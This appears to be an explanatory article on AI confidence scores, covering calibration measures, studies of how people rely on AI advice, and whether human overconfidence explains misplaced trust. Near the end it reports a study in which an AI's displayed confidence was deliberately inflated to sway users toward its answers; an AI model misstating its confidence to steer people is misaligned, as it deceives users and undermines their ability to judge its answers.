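# Overconfidence and cognitive dissonance as explanations of misplaced trust in AI confidence scores

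## Confidence scores, calibration and reliance

A confidence score is a probability or a label, such as "80%" or "high", that an AI system attaches to an answer to indicate how likely it is to be right. Programs that read medical scans, flag suspicious payments or answer questions in conversation can all supply one. People use the score to decide whether to follow the answer, check it or ignore it, which works only if the score is roughly accurate. Many systems produce scores that are too high, and researchers have turned to psychology to explain why people trust these scores more than they should.

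### Where the score comes from

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. It computes a raw number for every category, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. Softmax raises the constant *e* to the power of each raw number and divides each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to one. Raw numbers of 2, 1 and 0 become about 67%, 24% and 9%. The classifier returns the top category as its answer and the top probability as its confidence. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a current family of models that choose among listed options in this way.

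That arithmetic does not guarantee that answers given 67% confidence are right 67% of the time. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the probabilities of modern networks became less trustworthy even as the networks made fewer classification errors. The simplest remedy they tested, temperature scaling, divides all the raw numbers by one constant, which engineers choose using data held back from training. Dividing by 2 in the example above lowers the top probability from 67% to 51%. The top category stays the same, so the method changes a classifier's confidence but not its accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out.

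Researchers can get a confidence score from a language model in two ways. The first uses the probabilities that the model computes for tokens, the small units of text it generates. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a researcher can read off the probability of the token "B". Companies often hide these probabilities, and the common method is to ask the model for a score. With each question in *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) also asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, explaining that 100 meant complete certainty and 25 a random guess among four options. This number is itself generated text, and they caution that it may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

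The confidence that chat models state also seems to reflect human habits. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that on one test 91% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, much like the figures people give, compared with fewer than 1% of token probabilities. For the three models that allowed a comparison, the stated figures were nonetheless often slightly better calibrated than the token probabilities, which were higher. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is flawed because the models reasoned in writing first, and once a model has written that the answer is C, the probability of "C" at the end is bound to be high.

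### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and 70 of them are right. A calibrated system would have got 80 right, so this one is overconfident by ten points at that level. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) uses Guo and colleagues' definition of perfect calibration, under which an answer given at any confidence level *p* has probability *p* of being right. A single answer can't show whether a score is calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated system should get one in five of its 80%-confidence answers wrong.

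The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and compute

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where N is the total number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, acc(b) the share of those that are right and conf(b) their mean confidence. If the system above also gave 300 answers at 60%, of which 180 were right, its bins would hold a quarter and three quarters of the answers, with gaps of 0.10 and zero. The ECE is then 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.025.

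The result depends on the bin boundaries and doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Michael and colleagues therefore also report mean confidence minus accuracy, which is positive when a model is overconfident. However, overconfidence on some questions cancels underconfidence on others in this measure.

Users also need scores that separate right answers from wrong ones, a property called discrimination, which calibration does not measure. A system that answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and puts 70% on every answer has an ECE of zero, but its scores don't help a user find the 30 wrong answers. A second system also gets 70 right, but puts 95% on each right answer and 85% on each wrong one. Its ECE is 0.29, which is very poor, but a user who noticed the pattern could separate right from wrong without a mistake. Researchers often measure discrimination by the AUROC,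 the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first system has an AUROC of 0.5 and the second has an AUROC of 1.

*TCSAlgBench* (2026) tested models on research-level proofs in theoretical computer science and collected a confidence score with each proof. Claude Opus 4.8 had a calibration error of about 2% on a variant of the standard measure, lower than any other model tested, but the verifier accepted only about 2% of its proofs. A model with so few accepted proofs could get a low calibration error by giving every proof a very low confidence score, so the result does not show that Opus 4.8 can pick out the few proofs that succeed.

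Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found the reverse with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. They had the model list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, with a forecast for each. On the 87 that remained after an audit, the mean forecast was 61.7%, but the model solved only nine (10.3%), for an ECE of 0.513. Its AUROC was still 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more (23.5%), against 5 of the other 70 (7.1%). Nine successes, some of them from linked proofs, are too few to estimate discrimination with much precision, but the forecasts seem to have been somewhat useful for choosing problems and useless as probabilities. A user with enough feedback can learn to discount a score that is too high, but discounting doesn't help when right and wrong answers get the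 same score.

### Trust, reliance and the advice experiment

Trust in a system is separate from trust in its confidence scores. One doctor may think highly of a diagnostic program but ignore the percentage beside each diagnosis, while another thinks the program mediocre but believes it is nearly always right when it shows 95%. Both kinds of trust are attitudes, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is a behaviour, in which the person follows the advice instead of keeping their own answer. Raees and Papangelis make the same distinction in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice. They note that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust, and that measuring trust does not show whether people rely on AI when they should.

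Over-reliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Because these definitions depend only on whether the advice was right, even sensible use of an imperfect system involves some over-reliance. Suppose a system gives 80% confidence for every answer and is right 80% of the time, while the user alone would be right 60% of the time. A user who always follows the system improves from 60% to 80% accuracy but over-relies on one answer in five. To reduce over-reliance without rejecting good advice, the user needs some sign of which answers are wrong.

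Most experiments use what psychologists call a judge-advisor design, in which the participant is the judge and the AI system is the advisor. The participant first answers alone. For example, when asked whether a loan applicant will repay, she might answer "yes" with 60% confidence. She then sees the AI's answer, "no", with a confidence score of 85%, and gives a final answer. Since one of the two answers must be right, she over-relies on the AI if she switches to "no" and is wrong, and under-relies on it if she keeps "yes" and is wrong. If she and the AI had agreed on a wrong answer, the case would be harder to classify, because the advice may not have changed anything.

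Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked participants for an initial answer before showing them the AI's advice, and 4 showed the advice from the start (some did both). The initial answer lets researchers distinguish participants who followed the AI from those who would have given the same answer anyway. The experiments are limited as evidence about working life because 20 recruited novices and 7 used a simulated AI system. Simulation lets researchers set the displayed score and the true accuracy separately, but it makes the experiment somewhat less realistic.

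### More trust than is warranted

Whether someone trusts a confidence score too much depends on the standard used to judge their trust. By the accuracy standard, people should believe a score to the extent that it is accurate. If answers marked 90% are right 70% of the time, anyone who treats them as 90% certain trusts the score too much, regardless of what they knew about its accuracy. By the evidence standard, people should believe a score to the extent that the information they have supports it. Pareek, Boonprakong and colleagues (2026) use the accuracy standard in *Understanding, Mitigating, and Leveraging Cognitive Biases to Calibrate Trust*, where they define calibrated trust as trust in line with an AI system's actual capabilities and limitations.

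The standards can conflict when applied to the same act. A new user might be 75% sure of her own answer and see the AI give a different answer marked 90%. If answers marked 90% are right only 70% of the time, following the AI lowers her chance of being right, so she relies on it too much by the accuracy standard. But following it may still be reasonable if she has no record of the system's past answers and no reason to doubt the score. It would no longer be reasonable after she had seen forty answers marked 90% and learned that twelve were wrong.

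Users often have little evidence for judging an AI system's confidence. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel interviews Danny Oppenheimer, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, who points out that people practise from birth at reading other people's confidence from cues such as a furrowed brow or a slow reply, and that AI systems give them fewer such cues. A driver who runs out of petrol because the gauge was stuck has made a mistake, but we don't need a theory of bias to explain it. We need one only when people believe a score more than their evidence supports, and an experiment that only compares reliance with true accuracy cannot show that they did.

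### How well current systems are calibrated

How often users see misleading confidence scores depends on the AI system. In May 2026, Michael and colleagues reported results for 11 language models on six sets of questions, including science trivia, reading comprehension and law-school logic puzzles. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but 79% of their answers were right. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

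The nine-point gap is an average over very different cases. One test asked the models to guess the age at which an American of a given sex and current age would die, and to estimate the chance that the guess was within a stated number of years of the truth. Life tables supply the real probability. The models were far too confident when the margin was one year and not confident enough when it was twenty. Michael and colleagues explain that the models' confidence changes less with difficulty than their accuracy does. A harder set of questions would therefore have produced a larger average gap from the same models.

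Newer models vary just as much. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested several of them with a short quiz on reading values from charts. The table lists the results alongside those of Michael and colleagues and of Khaitan and colleagues.

| Task | Model | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six question sets | 11 models, average | 88% | 79% | +9 | Michael and colleagues |
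| Age at death, within 1 year | same models | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 | Michael and colleagues |
| Age at death, within 20 years | same models | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 | Michael and colleagues |
| Chart reading | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% | +0.8 | Sánchez |
| Chart reading | Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% | −7.8 | Sánchez |
| Chart reading | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% | +13.5 | Sánchez |
| Open conjectures | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% | +51.4 | Khaitan and colleagues |

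GPT-5.6 Sol is almost perfectly calibrated on charts, but its Ultra version is highly overconfident about conjectures. The two results are not fully comparable, because the chart scores give the model's confidence in an answer it has already produced, while the conjecture scores forecast whether it would find one. The list of conjectures also included only problems with forecasts of at least 50%, so a low success rate was certain to look like overconfidence. Even so, a person who had learned from the charts to trust the model's confidence scores would have been badly misled about the conjectures.

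Other measurements from 2026 show that overconfidence is common but no longer universal. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found that all eight models they tested were overconfident on hard questions that combine images and text. Confidence was 10.1 points too high for the best calibrated model, Claude Sonnet 5, and 59.6 points too high for the worst. Across the 15 models in ConfidenceBench, ECE ranged from 0.067 to 0.344, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Specialised systems can do better. The largest GLiDE model had a calibration error of 2.0% on an independently run leaderboard with hidden questions.

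Some developers have improved their models' calibration. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked models to match anonymous pieces of writing to their authors' ages. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 60 points for GPT-4o, released in 2024, and one point for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also declined to answer in 15 sessions. But DeepSeek V4, also a newer model, had some of the highest confidence in the study and, when it judged the texts blind, the lowest accuracy. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) likewise found that models tested in June 2026 had inflated confidence and that the leading models of July had improved.

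Discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, varies as much as calibration does. Kim and colleagues found that the confidence of the models they tested was largely useless for telling which portraits the models had judged correctly. Sánchez reports a similar result for AI agents searching a folder of financial documents, whose confidence was no lower when they were wrong. That test had only 41 questions, and an audit of its automatic grader found that several of the conclusions were sensitive to the grading. By contrast, confidence was informative in Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), *Frontier models need only one text*, where Claude Fable 5.2 named the right author of an anonymous text 87% of the time when its confidence was 25% or higher.

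A user therefore cannot discount confidence scores by the same amount for every model and task, and this alone will cause some misplaced trust. Pareek and colleagues ask what in human cognition contributes to the rest, and psychology has two well-known possible explanations. One is overconfidence, in which people are too sure of their own judgement, including their judgement that a machine's answer should be believed. The other is cognitive dissonance, in which people who have acted on a machine's advice find it uncomfortable to doubt it and ease the discomfort by believing the score.

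## Do people trust confidence scores more than they should?

To test whether people believe inaccurate confidence scores, researchers can keep an AI system's answers the same and change only the scores beside them. If one group then follows the system more than another, the scores must be the reason. Researchers did this in two linked online experiments with photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco, recruiting 126 people for each through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay.

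### A ten-point error that few people noticed

Participants looked at a photograph, chose one of the three cities, saw the AI's choice and confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The "AI" was a script that named the right city 70% of the time for everyone, and only the confidence scores differed between groups. The scores averaged 60% for an underconfident group, 70% for a calibrated group and 80% for an overconfident group, with 42 people in each. Individual scores stayed within 15 points of the group's average. People working alone got about 65% of the photographs right, so the AI was only slightly better.

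In the first experiment, participants practised on ten photographs without learning which answers were right, then said whether they thought the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 26% of those given an overconfident AI and 29% of those given an underconfident one chose the correct description, when random guessing would have produced 33%. Average trust in the AI's answers was nearly the same in all three groups, between 5.0 and 5.2 on a seven-point scale.

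Everyone then judged 30 more photographs, again without feedback. The researchers counted switching to a wrong AI answer as misuse, or over-reliance, and failing to switch to a right one as disuse, or under-reliance. They also recorded how often participants adopted the AI's answer and how much their accuracy rose between their initial and final answers.

Overconfident scores increased misuse, and underconfident scores increased disuse. Both groups gained less accuracy from the AI than the group shown calibrated scores, although all three received equally good advice. Participants evidently used the scores without correcting for the error in them.

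It is hard to fault these participants by the evidence standard, however, because they had almost no sign that anything was wrong. Even feedback on the practice photographs would not have helped much. The AI's average score was 80%, and it got seven out of ten right. A perfectly calibrated system with 80% confidence would get seven or fewer right about one time in three. The first experiment therefore shows only that people accept scores they cannot check.

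### Warning people about the scores

The second experiment supplied the missing evidence. Before the practice photographs, participants read that their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, with an explanation of the term. They had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and tick a box to confirm that they understood. After each practice photograph, they learned whether their final answer was right, and at the end they saw the AI's overall accuracy and their own.

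About 75% of the people with a miscalibrated AI now described it correctly, a large improvement. But they had just read the correct description, so the figure mainly measures whether they remembered and accepted it.

The warning also changed how people behaved in the 30 photographs that followed. The table gives the results for the second experiment.

| Average score (AI always 70% accurate) | Adoption | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy |
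|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, underconfident | 44.9% | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 points |
| 70%, calibrated | 58.8% | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 points |
| 80%, overconfident | 46.1% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |

Misuse no longer differed significantly between the groups. Among people with the overconfident AI, it was clearly lower than in the first experiment, so the warning worked as intended. But their disuse rose from 73.2% to 80.4%. The two changes roughly offset each other, so the accuracy they gained did not differ significantly.

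The disuse rates look alarming partly because the researchers seem to have included photographs that the participant had already got right, where there was nothing to switch. If participants began with the right city for 65% of the photographs that the AI also got right, disuse would be at least 65% even if they accepted every correction. On that assumption, people with the overconfident AI failed to correct about 23% of the mistakes it could have fixed in the first experiment and about 44% in the second. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that the seven-point rise in disuse was a substantial change in behaviour.

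Participants who learned that the scores were inaccurate also lost trust in the answers, although the answers were as good as those the calibrated group saw. Trust in the scores and trust in the answers were strongly correlated (0.65). Some loss of trust in the overconfident AI was reasonable, since a person who had taken 80% at face value should think less of the system on learning that the true figure was 70%. By the same reasoning, people who learned that their AI was underconfident should have followed it more, because it was better than its scores implied. Instead, they adopted its answers less often than the calibrated group did, and no more often than similar participants who had not been warned. Participants seem to have treated inaccurate scores as a sign of a bad system, whether the scores were too high or too low.

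The statement's wording may have contributed. To explain overconfidence, the statement gave the example of an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Anyone who took the example as a description of their own AI would have discounted its scores too heavily. The experiment also can't separate the statement's effect from the feedback's, and comparisons with the first experiment are between people recruited separately. Still, the experiment counts against the idea that people keep trusting a confidence score whatever they learn about it, because these participants gave up their trust quite easily, including some they should have kept.

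### High and low labels on logic puzzles

Many systems show confidence as a word such as "high" instead of a percentage. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle before and after seeing a simulated AI's answer, labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on half the puzzles, whereas people working alone in a pilot study had solved about 26%.

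Fregosi and colleagues classified each puzzle by whether the AI's confidence label matched the correctness of its answer. Eight puzzles were calibrated, meaning the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. Seven were miscalibrated, meaning it was either wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The other five had medium confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by only 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

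The study's design all but guarantees a large difference, so the result may not mean that calibration makes AI advice ten times as useful. Calibration is a property of many answers together, but the researchers sorted single answers by whether the label was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. Suppose each set contains equal numbers of high and low labels, and a participant who solves 26% of puzzles alone adopts every high-confidence answer and ignores every low-confidence one. With this same strategy, her accuracy rises to 63% on the calibrated puzzles, because she adopts only right answers, and falls to 13% on the miscalibrated puzzles, because she adopts only wrong ones.

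Real users couldn't sort the puzzles this way because they wouldn't know which answers were right, so they would see all the puzzles mixed together. The confidence label was accurate for eight of the 15 puzzles labeled high or low and misleading for the other seven, which made it almost useless as a guide. The experiment can measure how far people followed the label anyway.

Participants in the study by Fregosi and colleagues followed the AI's confidence a good deal. When they began with the right answer and the AI was wrong, their odds of giving up the right answer rather than keeping it were 0.46 if the AI's confidence was high and 0.14 if it was low. The odds for miscalibrated and calibrated puzzles are also 0.46 and 0.14, because among the puzzles the AI got wrong, the miscalibrated ones are those where its confidence was high. Since 0.46 is below one, people who had found the right answer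 usually kept it even against confident advice.

Low confidence labels had a stronger effect on people who began with the wrong answer when the AI was right. The equivalent measure, which compares staying wrong with switching to the right answer, was 0.53 for high confidence and 5.96 for low confidence, so a low label led most people to reject advice that would have corrected them. In this experiment, the damage from labels that were too low was at least as noticeable as the damage from those that were too high.

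Participants also rated the advice as more useful when the label was high (2.48 on a four-point scale) than when it was low (1.87). Ratings differed much less between calibrated and miscalibrated puzzles (2.21 and 2.09). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed which labels were wrong. That is possible, particularly for puzzles they had solved themselves, but the small gap could also arise if the calibrated set contained more high labels.

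Some of the differences may come from the puzzles. Everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, which Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge may have confounded the results. People gave up right answers least often when the AI showed medium confidence (0.07), even less often than when it showed low confidence. A simple response to the label would not produce that pattern. The researchers also kept wrong answers and misleading labels out of the first three puzzles so participants would not lose trust too early. Anyone who could solve those puzzles would have had some reason to believe the labels.

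### Clinicians and a breast-cancer system

People who know the subject may be harder to mislead than volunteers guessing about cities. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to judge ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone, then saw diagnoses from a working AI model that was 81% accurate. These diagnoses came first without scores, then with probabilities and, in later rounds, with markings of the suspected tumour as well. The clinicians rated their trust in each AI diagnosis and their agreement with it on a five-point scale.

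Rezaeian and colleagues counted a top probability below 90% as low confidence and anything else as high. Compared with diagnoses shown without a score, low scores reduced trust by 0.16 points and agreement by 0.19, and clinicians took longer to decide. High scores raised trust by 0.10 points and agreement by 0.11, but neither increase was statistically significant. The abstract calls the increase in trust substantial, but the results do not support that description.

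The abstract also reports that high scores led to over-reliance and reduced diagnostic accuracy. This finding matters more because it would be evidence that experienced professionals trust confident systems too much. Rezaeian and colleagues inferred over-reliance from a fall of 1.5 percentage points in accuracy with high scores rather than measuring it directly. They report this fall as significant (p = 0.020), but a fall of 8.7 points with low scores as far from significant (p = 0.675). A fall nearly six times as large should not be so much less significant when the comparisons are otherwise similar. The two p-values would fit the results well if they had been swapped by accident. The significant fall would then be the one with low scores, and the evidence for over-reliance would disappear.

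The scores may also not be what made clinicians hesitate. In the city experiments the researchers chose the scores, but here they came from a real model, which may well be less confident about images that are hard to interpret, and clinicians may have hesitated over those images because they found them hard too. The order of the rounds was also fixed, so practice and tiredness could affect the comparison with the earlier round that had no scores. And because clinicians did not record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, we can't tell whether those who agreed with it had changed their minds. The study provides some evidence that low scores make clinicians more cautious, but very little that high scores make them careless.

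### When people reject a confident accusation

In lie detection, people appear to trust an AI's confidence too little. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether short written accounts of accidents, operations and missed deadlines were true. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious lie-detection program, shown as a position on a scale from certain lie to certain truth. Participants gave their own judgement on the same scale. Half worked with a program described as 89% accurate and the rest with one described as 54% accurate, and the verdicts were correct at about those rates.

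Loconte and colleagues found that the more confident the accurate program was, the further participants' ratings were from its own, most of all when it judged an account to be a lie. They had expected the opposite, and they describe the result as an aversion to highly confident predictions.

The distance is a misleading measure of rejection, though. On a scale from 0 (certain lie) to 100 (certain truth), a barely confident accusation sits at about 45 and a very confident one at about 5. Someone who ignored the program and always answered 50 would be about 5 points from the first and 45 from the second, even with no aversion to confidence. People's own ratings are more informative. Adding the reported distances to the middle of each confidence band gives the approximate average ratings below.

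| Program's verdict | Program's rating | Average rating, 54% accurate program | Average rating, 89% accurate program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, lowest confidence | 45 | 51 | 53 |
| Lie, highest confidence | 5 | 45 | 31 |
| Truth, lowest confidence | 55 | 61 | 63 |
| Truth, highest confidence | 95 | 72 | 80 |

As the program became more confident that an account was a lie, its rating moved 40 points towards "lie". People's ratings moved in the same direction, but only by 22 points with the accurate program and about 6 with the inaccurate one, so they discounted its confidence heavily. With the accurate program, they gave confidence at least as much weight in accusations as in verdicts of truth, where their ratings moved only 17 points towards "truth". Their ratings were further from the program's when it made accusations because they generally leaned towards believing the accounts. Loconte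 and colleagues connect this lean with people's usual assumption that others are honest and with the social consequences of calling someone a liar.

Judged by accuracy, the participants gave some weight to confidence scores that deserved none, and too little weight to the accurate program's verdicts. Loconte and colleagues assigned the confidence levels at random, so a high-confidence verdict was no more likely to be right than a low-confidence one. But the accurate program's verdicts were right 89% of the time. The participants' ratings separated true accounts from lies with an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.90 for the program alone.

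Participants who thought they were better than the program at detecting lies tended to move further from its ratings (a correlation of 0.34). Most people are poor at this task, so this belief may explain some of the lost accuracy. But participants compared themselves with the program only after finishing, so repeatedly disagreeing with it might have led them to rate it lower.

### How the same belief produces opposite errors

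The city experiments show most clearly what an explanation of misplaced trust has to cover. Suppose a user thinks her own answer has probability *s* of being right, and the AI offers a different answer with a confidence score *c*, though its answers are actually right with probability *a*. If she believes the score and has nothing else to go on, she will follow the AI whenever *c* is greater than *s*. If her estimate of her own chances is accurate, she would do better to follow it whenever *a* is greater than *s*. The two rules differ only when *s* falls between *a* and *c*.

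If an AI is right 70% of the time but shows a confidence score of 80%, a user who is 75% sure of her own answer will switch to the AI's when she should keep hers. If the same AI shows 60%, a user who is 65% sure will keep her answer when she should switch. In both cases, believing the score lowers the user's accuracy by five percentage points. A user who is only 50% sure should follow the AI and will do so with either score. As the gap between the score and the AI's actual accuracy widens, more users choose wrongly because their own confidence lies between the two.

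Believing a score too readily therefore causes over-reliance when the score is too high and under-reliance when it is too low. A general faith in machines would explain only the over-reliance. It would have led the group with the underconfident AI in the first city experiment to follow the AI despite its modest scores, but they passed up correct answers instead. The calculation also assumes that the user knows how likely her own answer is to be right. If she overestimates this, she will sometimes keep her answer even when an inflated score favors switching, and the two mistakes may partly cancel out.

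## Three kinds of overconfidence and what each predicts

Psychologists have used the word "overconfident" for several different errors, including misjudging how likely one's own answers are to be right. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguished three.

Overestimation is thinking one's performance is better than it is. A student overestimates her score if she believes she got five out of ten on a quiz when she got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high relative to others, as when a student believes she came top of a class in which half the others beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. When researchers ask people to estimate figures such as the length of the Nile by giving ranges they are 90% sure are right, fewer than half of the ranges contain the true figure.

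A person can make one of these errors without making the others. Someone who is certain that she scored below five, when she scored eight, is overprecise but underestimates herself. However, an experiment that asks people how sure they are of a single answer can't separate overestimation from overprecision. If a person is 80% sure of an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, she has both overestimated her performance and been too sure of a belief. Moore and Healy found this problem in about 74% of the studies of overestimation they identified. Most experiments on AI advice have the same problem, because they ask for confidence one answer at a time.

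### How difficulty changes the error

Moore and Healy gave 82 people 18 quizzes of ten questions each and paid them partly for guessing scores accurately. After each quiz, participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. The table gives the averages. Overplacement here is the margin by which people thought they had beaten the other person, minus the actual margin.

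| Quiz | True score | Estimated own score | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | −1.36 |

People overestimated their scores on hard quizzes and slightly underestimated them on easy ones, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect. Overplacement showed the opposite pattern, so on hard quizzes people wrongly thought they had done worse than others even though they overestimated their own scores.

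Moore and Healy explain both results by imperfect information rather than vanity. Suppose a student expects to score 5 on a quiz, but it is hard and afterward she thinks she scored 1. She knows that such impressions can be wrong, so she estimates something in between, perhaps 1.8. She knows even less about how others did, so her estimate for them stays closer to 5, perhaps at 2.6. If her impression was accurate, she has overestimated her own score while believing that she did worse than the others. After an easy quiz, the same reasoning might lead her to estimate 8.2 for herself and 7.4 for others. Michael and colleagues also regard this kind of statistical regression as the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect.

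Overprecision was more persistent. Ranges that participants were about 90% sure of contained the true score only 73% of the time, and confidence exceeded accuracy at every level of difficulty. The error was much smaller after people had taken the quiz and had some basis for their estimates.

So "people are overconfident" is too vague to serve as a premise. The average overestimation can also be small. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people estimated their own accuracy at 70%, about four points too high, but only 81% of the answers they were completely sure of were right.

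### The argument and its missing step

The argument from overconfidence to misplaced trust can be set out in three lines:

1. People are overconfident in their own judgement.
2. Deciding to believe an AI's confidence score is a judgement.
3. Therefore people believe AI confidence scores too readily.

The evidence for the first line is mostly about how people rate their own answers. Overrating those doesn't imply overrating answers from other sources. When another source's answer conflicts with a person's own, overrating their own is a reason to reject the other.

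A short calculation makes this precise. Take a question with two possible answers, and let *p* be the probability that the user is right and *q* the probability that the AI is right. Assume that their errors are independent, so that knowing whether one of them is wrong tells us nothing about the other. They disagree when exactly one is right. The AI is right and the user wrong with probability *q*(1 − *p*), and the reverse happens with probability *p*(1 − *q*). When they disagree, therefore,

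P(AI is right) = *q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)]

This is above one half exactly when *q* is greater than *p*, so the user does best to follow whichever of the two is more accurate. The higher she believes *p* to be, the less likely she should think the AI is to be right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports behaviour consistent with this. Each extra point of confidence before the advice was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation.

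In every case in the table below, the user is right 60% of the time. The cases differ in how accurate she thinks she is, how accurate the AI is, and the confidence score it displays.

| Case | User's accuracy, true / believed | AI's accuracy, true / displayed | Chance the AI is right, as she sees it | True chance | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Overconfident user, honest score | 60% / 80% | 70% / 70% | 37% | 61% | Rejects good advice |
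| (b) Accurate self-view, inflated score | 60% / 60% | 55% / 80% | 73% | 45% | Accepts bad advice |
| (c) Overconfident user, inflated score | 60% / 80% | 70% / 90% | 69% | 61% | Accepts good advice |

In case (a), overconfidence produces under-reliance. The user and the AI disagree on 46% of questions, and she keeps her own answer every time, so her accuracy stays at 60% when it could have been 70%.

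In case (b), she isn't overconfident about herself, but the AI's inflated score is enough to make her over-rely on it, which lowers her accuracy from 60% to 55%. Overconfidence would have helped her. If she had believed she was right 85% of the time, she would have put the AI's chance of being right at 41% and kept her own answer, which was more likely to be right.

In case (c), the two errors roughly cancel. A displayed score of 86% would have brought her estimate to the true figure of 61%, and any score above 80% would have led her to the right decision.

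People and AI systems may well fail on the same questions, so their errors may not be independent. Following the AI in case (a) would still be the better choice. If both were wrong on the same 20% of questions, instead of the 12% that independence implies, the AI would be right in 67% of disagreements instead of 61%. A more difficult complication is that the user's self-confidence may depend on the AI's score. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that people's self-confidence moves towards the confidence the AI displays.

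The 20-point overestimation in the example is also large. With an error of about the average size just mentioned, a user who was right 60% of the time would think she was right 64% of the time, and she would still follow an AI that correctly displayed 70% confidence. Overestimation changes decisions only when the AI's score falls between the user's true accuracy and the accuracy she thinks she has.

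The hard-easy effect complicates the simple argument, because people tend to underestimate themselves on easy questions. A user who is right 90% of the time but believes 85% would wrongly defer to an AI with an accurate score of 87%. Overestimation therefore predicts too little reliance on the AI for hard questions, and underestimation predicts too much for easy ones. Overplacement might predict the opposite. If people compare themselves with a machine as Moore and Healy's participants compared themselves with each other, they will overrate the machine on hard questions and underrate it on easy ones. That comparison matters most when the system displays no score and the user has to guess how well it did.

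### When an inflated score helps

If case (c) is common, a designer could improve people's decisions by exaggerating an AI's confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* with four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing people's income from census data. Participants marked an answer and their confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale and could then move their marker. The "AI" was really the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

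Vodrahalli and colleagues used several thousand of these responses to model when people change their answers after advice, and by how much. They then looked for the distortion of the AI's score that would most improve the predicted final answers. To distort a score, they took its log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong), multiplied it by one constant, added another and converted the result back into a probability. The recommended answer stayed the same. Adding 1 to the log-odds, for instance, turns a score of 70% into 86%, almost exactly the correction that the user in case (c) needs.

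The distorted scores improved final accuracy and confidence on nearly all the tasks in a test with new participants, 50 for each task. When Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated the test with British participants, final accuracy was higher with the distorted scores than with the original ones, by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant when they combined the American and British data.

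The result doesn't show that the exaggeration worked by offsetting overconfidence. The AI was more accurate than people working alone on every task (90% against 64% on the paintings), so anything that made people follow it more was likely to help. The gains were largest on the two tasks where the advice was most accurate. In a smaller additional experiment, again with paintings, some participants saw the same very high confidence beside every answer, so they couldn't use it to decide which answers to doubt. After adjustment for differences in initial responses, their accuracy rose by 29.1 points, against 28.5 with the fitted distortion and 19.0 with the original scores. These figures are rough, with only about 25 people in each group, but people seem to have gained from following a more accurate adviser more often, regardless of whether its scores helped them judge particular answers.

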